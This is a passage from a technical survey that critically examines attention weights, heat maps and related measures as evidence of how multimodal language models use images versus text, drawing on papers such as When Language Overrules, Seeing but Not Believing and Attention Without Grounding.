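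Calculated separately, the two heads' MDIs are unchanged by the copying, at 3.3 for the first and 270 for the second. But the first head already gave nearly all its attention to the image, so that total could hardly grow and is now spread over five times as many image tokens. The combined index therefore rises to about 75, even though text's share of the attention falls from a half to a third. Averaging over generated tokens, layers or test questions can have the same effect.

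ChatTS-14B seems to have followed this pattern. Its published indices imply that text's share of the attention fell from 85% to 75% with five copies and 73% with ten, while the MDI, which is meant to measure text dominance, more than quadrupled. The model is therefore a poor example of text drawing attention away from the other input.

The averaging may not explain the whole rise, because the scores probably changed as well. In every layer before the late ones, the copies alter the vectors of the tokens after them. They also push tokens further apart, and many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which tends to lower the score between two tokens when they are far apart. *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (2026) reports that position also matters when tokens are removed. After LLaVA-1.5's image tokens were cut from 576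 to 64, the image's share of attention depended on the positions assigned to the remaining tokens as well as on their number. Isolating the effect of the count would require copying tokens while keeping their positions comparable, and then reporting the index for each head. The revised version of *When Language Overrules* acknowledges possible confounds in the copying test.

Another explanation for a high MDI is that text tokens get higher scores before the softmax. *Look on Demand* (2026) found that these scores were about 2.5 times as high for text tokens as for image tokens, averaged over 35 layers. The ratio means little, because adding the same number to every score would change it without changing any attention weight. But higher scores for text tokens would produce an MDI above 1 however few image tokens there were. One proposed cause of the difference is a mismatch between the key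 vectors of images and text.

"Dilution" also has a second meaning, which the algebra does support. As a model writes a long answer, its own words join the sequence and compete with the image for attention. The number of image tokens stays fixed, so their total share of attention tends to fall. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) derives this by splitting the softmax denominator into an image part and a text part. Text gains attention here because there are more text tokens, whereas in the case Wu and colleagues describe, it supposedly gains attention because there are more non-text tokens.

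The other two causes have weaker support. On model design, the 2025 version compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose late-layer MDI is about twice as high, and suggests that deeper integration of image and text increases text dominance. But the two models also differ in their language components, training data and number of tokens per image. On the task, the paper points out that text got more than its proportional share of attention in the audio and time-series tests, where the prompt contained essential instructions, but it did not vary the instructions to see whether the attention changed.

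### Removing image tokens

If too many image tokens cause text dominance, removing some should reduce it. Wu and colleagues removed image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that received the most attention from a summary token, a vector in which the vision encoder collects information about the whole picture. With 90% of the image tokens removed, the late-layer MDI fell from 17.37 to 1.84. The drop from 10.23 to 0.86 cited in the abstract is for the middle layers with 95% removed. The researchers concluded that the model made better use of visual information.

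Deleting image tokens would lower the MDI even if the model made worse use of the image. In the earlier example, 20 text tokens receive 40% of the attention and 600 image tokens receive 60%. Suppose 60 of the image tokens hold half of the image's weight, and the other 540 are deleted. In one head with unchanged scores, the MDI drops from 20 to 4 because the remaining image tokens have above-average weights, yet the image's total share falls from 60% to 43%. For LLaVA, the published late-layer figures imply that text held about 80% of the attention both before and after 90% of the image tokens were deleted.

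The revised paper adds what the first version lacked most, which is accuracy. It also compares the informed choice of tokens with a random one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from MVBench, a video benchmark, the results were:

| Video tokens kept | Accuracy | Late-layer MDI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 523.83 |
| The half with the most attention | 64% | 271.68 |
| A random half | 58% | 313.70 |

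Random deletion cut the MDI by 40%, and accuracy fell by 3 points. The paper gives no error bars, but with 2,000 questions a difference of that size is probably more than chance. A lower MDI therefore does not by itself mean better use of the video. In the two-head example, deleting a random half of the image tokens would reduce the MDI from 30 to about 19, a similar relative drop, without changing how either head scores anything. The benefit came from keeping the right tokens, presumably because the others were distracting or added noise.

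On 500 questions from MMBench-EN, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.4% with all its image tokens, 73.6% with the best quarter and 70.6% with a random quarter. The first two scores are indistinguishable in a sample of that size. Most of the tokens were redundant for these questions, which agrees with what Lan and colleagues found when they deleted tokens at random. But if the redundant tokens had been lowering the model's accuracy by diluting its attention, removing them should have raised the score.

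### High MDI where the image matters most

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also grouped test samples by MDI and compared accuracy with and without the image. Accuracy fell most on the samples with the highest MDI, from 30% to 10% when the image was removed. The researchers interpret this as misallocated attention, since these questions need the image but the model attends to the text instead.

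That could explain why accuracy was only 30% to begin with. But the simplest conclusion is that the MDI does not measure reliance on text. If it did, it should have been highest where the model can do without the image, but it was highest where removing the image did the most damage. On these samples the model got something important from the image, through attention weights that the MDI classes as extreme text dominance.

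The token count could again be one reason. Some models use more tokens for larger pictures, and a large, detailed picture may well come with a question that can't be answered without it. If attention is split evenly between text and image, doubling the number of image tokens doubles the MDI. Grouping samples by the image's total share of attention, or comparing only pictures of the same size, would show whether any of the pattern remains.

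The paper also pairs the microscope picture with a question about a labelled diagram of a neuron. On the diagram question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 72% of its attention to text, had an MDI of 7.1 and chose the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues write that it relied on knowledge about where the myelin sheath is usually found. Two examples can illustrate this explanation but not test it. The model may have turned to the text because it had trouble reading the diagram's labels.

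### Why a weight is not a contribution

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before MLLMs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which Wu and colleagues cite, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied language models built on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that substituting very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the substitute weights separately for each example, whereas a trained model must use the same method to compute its weights for every input. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation,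 and that whether attention provides one depends on what we want from an explanation.

The dispute was partly about words, but for transformers part of the problem is arithmetic. A head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

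Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a method. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the head's final transformation, the head's output is

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$$

They therefore measured the length of $\alpha_j f(x_j)$ instead of $\alpha_j$ alone. In BERT, the marker that separates two passages of text gets very large weights, but its transformed vectors are small, so it contributed little by the new measure. In general, larger weights go with smaller vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). The marker's small contribution fits an earlier suggestion that a head puts its weight on the marker when it has nothing useful to collect, since its weights must still add up to 1.

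Tokens that absorb attention in this way are called attention sinks, and in current models the main one is usually the first token in the sequence. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that the mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Its vector therefore contains no information about the question or the picture, however much later tokens attend to it.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that a single text token took 40–65% of the attention from the question in the seven full-attention models it examined. Such a sink can dominate the MDI. Suppose again that there are 20 text tokens and 600 image tokens, and that the sink takes 50% of the attention, the other text 20% and the image 30%. The MDI is 70. Without the sink it would be about 21, so most of the apparent text dominance comes from one token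 that carries no information about the input.

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured attention per token in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs, counting the system prompt (the standard instructions at the start of every input) separately from the user's question. After the first two layers, the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and its average token received 472 times as much as the average image token. The paper's explanation is that a few "anchor" tokens gather information from the whole input in the early layers, after which the model needs the image tokens less.

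The system prompt's tokens can't be anchors that carry visual information, because they come before the image in LLaVA's input and the mask prevents them from attending to it. Anchors could only carry visual information if they came after the image. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-13B performed as well on average with half its image tokens removed after layer 2, so the model didn't need those tokens in later layers. But the system prompt's 85% share of attention is more simply explained as an attention sink.

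Image tokens can be sinks too, so a large share of attention on the image doesn't prove that the model is using it. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens, mostly in the background, got high weights whichever word the model was processing. Blocking the text tokens' attention to them barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced it significantly. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that, in four full-attention models, such tokens received 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the length of the attention output vector. When the researchers neutralised these tokens, accuracy changed by at most three points and most of the freed attention went to the text sink, as in an example in *VisiPruner* (2025). This edit would therefore raise the MDI, although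 the model's answers would be nearly the same.

Some attention sinks do affect a model's output. In Gemma 4, most layers attend to only a limited stretch of the sequence, so the question is too far from the start to reach the text sink. Some image tokens act as sinks in those layers instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and neutralising them changed the output. Researchers therefore have to check in each model whether a heavily weighted token matters.

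It is also unclear how much a model gains from moving the attention wasted on sinks to the rest of the image. Kang and colleagues shifted 60% of the sinks' attention to other image tokens in selected heads, and scores rose on all their benchmarks, mostly by a point or two. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. Doing the same in every head left that model unable to answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues raised attention on the relevant object by up to 2.6 times, and accuracy did not change. If a shortage of attention on the image were the main cause of modality bias, changes this large should have raised scores more.

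The length of the weighted value vector is a better guide than the weight, but it is still limited, since two long vectors can cancel out and later layers may not use what a head has added. The labels "text" and "image" are also a problem, because they describe where a token came from, and after a few layers its vector may contain information from elsewhere. In ten models, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) traced information about a picture's main object into the tokens of the word "ASSISTANT" and the colon after it, and found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its importance. If a later token attends to "ASSISTANT", the MDI counts this as attention to text, although some of the information it collects came from the picture.

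*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that text took the overwhelming majority of attention in the last layer of a video model. The paper treated the raw attention values as not directly comparable across modalities, so it discarded the text tokens and compared only audio with video. This avoids the text sink but not sinks among the remaining tokens, and the comparison can no longer measure text dominance.

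### The same pattern with and without a picture

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses attention shares to explain bias, but it is also the clearest warning against doing so. It first showed that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers confidently when there is nothing to see. Asked for the colour of a fox with no picture, or with pure noise, the model named colours such as brown or grey. Text received more than 90% of the attention, even when there were more image tokens than text tokens. The researchers attributed this imbalance to the gap between image and text representations and to the small amount of training on images compared with text.

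Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared attention maps for the question "Is there a bed in the image?" with a real picture, with noise and with no picture. The three maps looked similar, and in each of them most of the attention went to special tokens with little meaning, not to the image or the question. They took this as a sign that the model neglects the image. But the words of the question also received little attention, and the model presumably does not neglect those, so a low share of attention is weak evidence of neglect.

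An attention pattern that appears with or without a picture can't show whether an answer is based on the picture or on a language prior. Any difference between the two would have to be in the small share of attention outside that pattern, in the value vectors, or in vectors that already contained information from the image. The maps were compared by eye for only one question, so a careful measurement might reveal differences that are hard to see in them. That measurement would still have to compare biased and unbiased answers to the same question, which adding up the attention to all text tokens and all image tokens does not do.

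## Whether heat maps show what an answer depended on

The total attention on an image doesn't show where in the image that attention goes. A heat map shows this by colouring each part of the image according to the attention weight it received. Researchers often present heat maps as evidence that a model focused on the right part of the image, or failed to.

A heat map may mark the region that holds the evidence, mark the region the answer depended on, or be a sign that the answer is correct. None of these implies the others. For example, suppose a model outputs "red" when asked the colour of a dog's collar. The map may be brightest on the collar even though the model would have given the same answer with the collar painted over, and the collar may be blue.

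### How researchers make a heat map

A model produces the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so a heat map usually starts with the weights that this token gives to the image tokens. Let $a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight on image token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The researcher chooses a set of layers $L$ and averages over them and over all $H$ heads:

$$e_j = \frac{1}{|L|\,H}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(\ell,h)}$$

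For a picture with 576 image tokens, this gives 576 numbers, which the researcher arranges in the same 24 × 24 grid as the patches the tokens came from. The researcher then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, smooths it and lays it over the picture in colour.

The choice of layers makes a large difference. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, scored maps from different layers against boxes that people had drawn around the evidence. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random patch touching the box has a higher value than a random patch outside it, so 50% is chance. These are averages over four sets of questions about writing in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics:

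| Model | First half of layers | Second half | Last layer | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.2% | 78.0% | 70.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 79.5% | 75.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.3% | 67.6% | 65.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.5% | 65.9% | 51.2% | 80.0% |

Gemma's attention appears to distinguish the evidence from the rest of the picture clearly in a plot of its best layers, but hardly at all in a plot of its last layer.

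What a heat map shows also depends on which heads it includes. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares maps for tasks in which the model has to find an object from a description. A map averaged over all heads centred on the object, and so did a map made from only 20 heads that specialise in retrieving visual information. Without those 20, most of the concentration disappeared. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that heads also differ in how much they affect the answer. Suppressing the selected heads' attention to the image lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 12 points, compared with at most 2.5 points for random sets of 200 or 400 heads. An average over all heads therefore includes many that hardly affect the answer.

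Some researchers use attention rollout instead of an average. Rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much the answer draws on each input token through other tokens. *FaithEyes* (2026) applied rollout to only the last four layers because the result over all layers was nearly uniform. Other researchers take the map from the vision encoder, where the choice of layer matters just as much. In an example from *CAR* (2026), the top 1% of patches received 4% of the attention at layer 10 of InternVL3.5-8B's encoder and 25% at layer 23. At layer 23, attention sinks absorbed so much of the weight that the map revealed little about the picture's content.

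The way a heat map is cleaned up and coloured can also mislead. Liu and colleagues replaced any value more than ten times as large as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average, because they regard such isolated spikes as noise. Some of the spikes may well have been sinks, and removing those hides where much of the weight went. The colour scale usually runs from the lowest to the highest value within the image, so an ordinary heat map doesn't show the image's total share of attention and can't reveal text dominance. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), for example, changing the capitalisation of words in the prompt moved attention from the image to the text, while the attention left on the image became more concentrated on the target object. A heat map of the result would look better than before, even though the image was getting less attention overall.

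### Right region, wrong answer

Liu and colleagues used boxes from VisualCOT, a dataset in which people marked the part of each picture that contains the answer. They compared the average attention to tokens inside and outside the box, separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly. In all six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, the later layers gave more attention to the evidence whether the answer was right or wrong. They conclude that a model often perceives the evidence but fails to use it, which they call "seeing but not believing".

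"Later" is a loose description. The best layers were 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which are around the middle, and 13 to 16 of 40 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which are before it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B they were 18, 22 and 24 of 28. The researchers chose these layers for their agreement with the boxes on 100 sample questions, so part of the agreement comes from the selection. However, the second half of the layers did better than chance without any such selection.

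It is doubtful that this amounts to perceiving the evidence, because the evidence in these four datasets is nearly always writing. Layers that attended to any writing, whatever the question, would also score above chance when the box surrounds a word or number. Comparing the maps for two different questions about the same receipt would show how much of the pattern depends on the question.

A model can also attend to the right region without reading it correctly. For example, a model asked for the total on a receipt could attend to the right line even if its vision encoder had blurred the digits. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where the attention map marked the right region but the text described a wrong attribute, and interprets them as the model overriding visual evidence. However, the attention weights don't show whether the image tokens in that region contained the correct attribute.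 To find out, one would have to recover the attribute from the tokens' vectors.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure to use the evidence. The language component may be too strong for the vision component, and models may have a general difficulty using relevant material surrounded by irrelevant material. In one example, the model's answer mentioned a "nano receiver" that was not in the picture, which they attribute to how often the phrase appears alongside the brand name Logitech in training data. They base both explanations on earlier work and did not test either.

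They did test a remedy. They darkened each picture according to its heat map, so that a patch with the lowest attention kept half its brightness, and gave the model the darkened picture with the question. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose in all eight models, by 5.7 points on average. The gains ranged from 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

Those two models did not use their own heat maps, though. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for all four. The average gain was 5.8 points in these models and 5.5 points in the four that used their own maps. Highlighting the evidence therefore seems to help regardless of which model's attention located it, so the gain doesn't show that a model had located the evidence itself.

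The darkened picture also came with a new prompt, with an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction alone could increase exact matches, since most of the answers are words in the picture. A different instruction, to focus on the most relevant visual evidence, changed the result by less than a point, but it did not limit the model to words from the picture. A cleaner test would use the new prompt with the original picture, and with a picture in which a random region was bright.

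The remedy does support the more modest conclusion that the model could already read the evidence but had trouble singling it out. This follows if the highlighting is what corrected the answer, because darkening the background adds no detail to the evidence. But the heat map was supposed to show that the model had already singled the evidence out. Either later steps lost this selection, as Liu and colleagues believe, or the averaged weights never reflected the selection that the answer depended on.

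### Opposite trends with depth

*Seeing but Not Believing* also reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B shifts from text towards the image in deeper layers. For the same model, however, Wu and colleagues' MDI rises from the middle to the late layers, which indicates a shift towards text.

Liu and colleagues used relative attention per token (RAPT), which divides the average attention per token of one kind by the average over all tokens. If $A_M$ is the share of attention on modality $M$, $|M|$ its number of tokens and $N$ the number of tokens in the input, then

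$$\mathrm{RAPT}_M = \frac{A_M/|M|}{1/N}$$

With 20 text tokens, 600 image tokens and 60% of the attention on the image, the RAPT is 12.4 for text and 0.62 for the image. Dividing the text RAPT by the image RAPT gives the MDI, which is 20 here. The MDI equals this ratio for any input made up only of text and image. If both papers had used the same weights from the same layers, their results could not point in opposite directions. They do agree that text gets more attention per token than the image, which is the case at every depth in Liu and colleagues' plot.

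The choice of layers is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Liu and colleagues looked at every layer and found that the image got little attention in layers 6–11, while layers 16–26 focused sharply on parts of it. Wu and colleagues' early, middle and late pairs of layers leave out all of layers 6–11 and most of layers 16–26. Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the trend, again for 20 text tokens and 600 image tokens:

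| Layers | Image's share of attention | MDI |
|---|---|---|
| 6–11 | 10% | 270 |
| Middle two | 30% | 70 |
| 16–26 | 35% | 56 |
| Last two | 20% | 120 |

Comparing layers 6–11 with layers 16–26 shows a strong shift towards the image, but comparing the middle two with the last two shows a shift towards text. There is some evidence that the end of LLaVA is unusual. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA's attention over the image narrowed abruptly at layer 2, changed little for 28 layers and spread out again at the last layer. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the finding concerns how attention is distributed within the image, not the image's share of total attention.

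The papers also used different questions, and Liu and colleagues measured attention only for the first token of the answer, while Wu and colleagues included all generated tokens. A text sink that grows stronger in the last layers would also raise the MDI. Plotting both measures for every layer of a single run would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of layers.

Liu and colleagues compare the shift to a person reading the question and then looking at the picture. But the plot covers only the position where the answer begins, and information from the image may already have reached the question's tokens in earlier layers.

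### Covering patches of a chest X-ray

Researchers have to change a region to find out whether an answer depended on it. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) for models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. Doctors might rely on a heat map to check such an answer.

They divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, covered one patch at a time with grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. The 256 results form a causal map. They then compared it with a heat map of the attention from the last text token, averaged over all heads and layers 10–20. Their measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. They also calculated how much of each map fell inside the box that a radiologist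 had drawn around the finding. The results for PadChest, a public collection of X-rays, were:

| Model | Rank correlation | Causal map inside box | Attention inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

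The fine-tuning had trained MedGemma to give the same answer when a question was reworded. The most consistent version had the most negative correlation, so more consistent answers did not come with more faithful maps. Qwen3-VL, tested on a coarser 8 × 8 grid, directed the most attention to the box, although covering patches there had little effect.

The negative correlations, which Sadanandan and Behzadan describe as attention running against causal importance, are too small to support much more than the absence of a useful relationship between the two. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of about +0.05 to +0.06. The correlations on PadChest were stronger, between −0.20 and −0.26, when the researchers counted the size of each patch's effect regardless of its direction. Attention sinks in the background could produce such a pattern.

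LLaVA-RAD shows why a correlation can't be taken at face value. It is the only model in the table with a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, the clearest sign of text dominance among these models. When the image makes almost no difference to the answer, it hardly matters whether two maps of the image's influence agree.

Another test used CheXlocalize, a dataset in which radiologists outlined each finding exactly. No heat map from a multimodal model had more than 22% of its weight inside the outline, but the figure was only 21% for one of the two X-ray classifiers that served as a positive control. An outline may cover a small part of the X-ray, so the share has to be compared with what other regions would get. A comparison of this kind on PadChest is better evidence that the maps miss the finding. MedGemma's attention overlapped less with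 the true box (a score of 0.037) than with a shifted copy of it (0.042) or with random boxes elsewhere (0.048 and 0.052).

Covering one patch at a time can understate the importance of patches that matter together. An enlarged heart extends over many patches, so when one is covered, the others still show the enlargement. Each patch may therefore have almost no effect alone, which would pull the correlation towards zero even for a faithful heat map. The researchers tried other ways of filling the covered patch and never got a positive correlation for MedGemma or Qwen3-VL, but changing the fill does not address the redundancy between patches.

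Their test of CheXagent-2-3b, a model built for chest X-rays, avoids the problem by covering the whole box at once. CheXagent's attention weights are not accessible, so they could only compare the effect of covering the box with that of covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the model's preference for its answer more than covering the random region did, by 0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. CheXagent's answers therefore depended on the right region in one of the two collections. This exception concerns only the model's use of the X-ray, because there was no heat map to check.

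### Why attention and effect come apart

Part of the mismatch follows from how attention works. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) examines what happens to a head's output when a token disappears and the other weights grow to fill the gap. If $o$ is the head's output and token $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and value vector $v_i$, the output changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

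The effect of deleting a token depends on its weight and on how much its value differs from the output. For simplicity, take values that are single numbers and an output of 4. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 changes nothing, but deleting one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 22 reduces the output to 2. The first token would still be the brighter one on a heat map of the weights. When several tokens are deleted together, the effect of each also depends on which others are deleted, so no map with one fixed number per patch can predict the effect of every combination.

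Reading a heat map also involves assuming that each image token contains only what its own patch shows, although the vision encoder mixes information between patches. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested a model on pictures of shapes marked with letters on a blank canvas. When the researchers hid the image tokens in the box around one shape from all text tokens, the model still named that shape's letter every time. When they hid every image token closer to that shape than to any other, it still did so in 84.2% of cases. A map could therefore correctly show which tokens the model used and still be brightest in the background.

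Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, looked for influential tokens inside the vision encoder by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. They recorded the score for a clean picture, then for a noisy copy, and then for the noisy copy with one token's vector, at one layer, replaced by its value from the clean run. The causal contribution of that vector is the fraction of the lost score that it restores:

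$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and returns to 0.27 with the patch, $\Gamma$ is 0.7. Over 100 pictures, the correlation between $\Gamma$ and a token's overlap with the described object was only 0.062. In six larger models, including DeepSeek-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

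The measure of overlap makes these figures hard to interpret. It divides the area that the patch and the object's box share by the area they cover together, so a patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores 0.05. In the paper's main example, a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 has an overlap of 0.049. The researchers present this as a near miss, but the patch could be in the middle of the object. The correlation also combines large and small boxes, so a patch in the same position can score differently depending on the size of the box. Classifying each patch as inside or outside the box would be clearer. However, some of the most influential tokens had no overlap, so at least part of the influence came from tokens outside the object.

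Attention maps can be faithful. The model in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) has a component trained to select regions of the picture. Masking the regions this component attended to most reduced accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that requires finding details, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions reduced it to 77.7%. Presumably the map is faithful because the model's reasoning relies on what this component selects. In ordinary models, faithfulness may vary from one input to the next. *AnswerMap* (2026) attributes this finding to *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song et al., 2026), which often found that no single attended region was necessary for the answer.

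### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann and colleagues studied whether a heat map can show that an answer is likely to be correct. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,090 questions, mostly about whether objects were present, how many there were and where they were. For each map, they counted the separate clusters among the patches with the most attention and calculated spatial entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is spread out.

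The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for clusters and −0.012 for entropy, both indistinguishable from zero. PaliGemma's attention on a picture of a dog on a surfboard was among the most concentrated in the dataset, yet the model said that the dog had no collar when it was clearly wearing a red one. Attention was scattered in 22% of the correct answers, often for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, where a scattered map is appropriate.

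Both measures describe the shape of a map and ignore its location. A tight cluster on the surfboard counts the same as a tight cluster on the collar. The result is good evidence against trusting a map just because it looks sharp, but it doesn't show that attention to the right region is unrelated to correctness. It also combines questions of very different difficulty and models of very different accuracy (Qwen2-VL got 28.8% right and PaliGemma 78.6%), which could hide a relationship within one model. When the researchers used only the most influential heads, attention explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma and less than 1% for the other two models.

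The location of attention seems to contain some information about whether an answer is correct. Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question. The network distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. Asking LLaVA the same question ten times and checking how often its answers agreed did slightly better, at 0.784, and needed no access to the model's internals.

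A heat map can fail to predict whether an answer is correct and still mark something the model relies on. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues take this as proof that attention is causally necessary, but they report no result for masking a random 30%, which would also have lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Building a map from answers

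*AnswerMap* proposes replacing attention with the model's own answers to simpler questions. The method cuts a picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows each band to the model separately. Each time, it asks whether the thing in question is present and records the probability of "yes". The value of each cell in the resulting 8 × 8 map is the product of two probabilities:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \times p_j^{\text{col}}$$

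If the probability is 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. The map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for covering the cells one by one. Since it needs only output probabilities, it also works on closed models, and the paper includes examples from GPT-6-sol. If a picture contains two matching objects in different rows and columns, the map also wrongly highlights the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross.

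The researchers tested the map in two ways. They asked the model to point to the object and checked whether the point fell where the map was high. They also covered the eight highest cells, an eighth of the picture, and counted how many correct answers changed. The main results for Qwen3-VL-4B were:

| Map | Agreement with pointing (chance 0.5) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
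| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The questions in TextVQA are about text in pictures, and those in GQA are about objects and how they relate. Attention did worse than chance on the pointing test because much of it went to sinks, which stayed in the same place whatever the question was. It did better in Qwen3-VL-8B, where it scored 0.63. The comparison used the best layer but did not select the best heads, except in one version that chose heads separately for each picture and did no better than chance.

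The second test gives direct evidence that many answers depended on the marked region, and unlike the masking result from Mann and colleagues, it includes a random control. But covering one cell at a time did almost as well, and in the three other models tested, the two methods were within a point of each other. On this test, AnswerMap's main advantage is that it needs less computation.

AnswerMap can also help detect when a model wrongly says that an object is in a picture. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times when asked if an object was present, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The highest value in the map tended to be lower for the wrong answers and separated them from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.833. The map was less useful for correcting answers. Adding an enlarged crop of the marked region raised accuracy on TextVQA from 91.6% to 92.4%, a net gain of four questions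 out of 500.

The paper says that the method guarantees reliance on the image. This is true of a location calculated from the map, since the bands differ only in what they show, but not of the answer the map is supposed to explain. The model gave that answer in a separate run, with the whole picture and a different question, and could have based it on a language prior. The map shows which parts of the picture the model identifies as relevant when it is given each part alone.

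The researchers blanked the whole picture to see which answers needed it. Covering only the marked region changed 57.4% of the answers that had changed with the blank picture and 22.0% of those that had not, so the picture was influencing some answers that the model could also have given without it. The map's highest value did not distinguish the two groups (AUROC 0.49). A map can therefore have a clear peak on the right object even when the model would have given the same answer to a blank picture.

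## Scoring the joint effect of image and text on an answer

A heat map covers only the picture, so researchers sometimes add a second map that scores the words. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that such a pair of maps can give false reassurance. Its example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. The model may have relied on a phrase in the notes and ignored the X-ray, but if one map highlights the lungs and the other highlights symptoms, a doctor would probably assume that it had combined the image and the text.

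Even two faithful maps leave out how a word and a patch work together. Suppose an answer gets a score of 2 when both are present and 0 when both are missing. Four different models could produce this:

| Model | Word only | Patch only | Both | Map score, word | Map score, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two effects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
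| Uses only the word | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each map score averages what the part adds when the other is missing and when it is present. These maps would expose the model that ignores the patch, but the other three models get identical maps. One more number separates those three, the interaction:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{word}) - f(\text{patch}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The joint effect is 0 for the model that adds the effects of image and text, 2 for the model that needs both, and −2 for the model for which either is enough. Scores for single words or patches can't capture this effect because it is a property of the pair.

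### Following relevance through the layers

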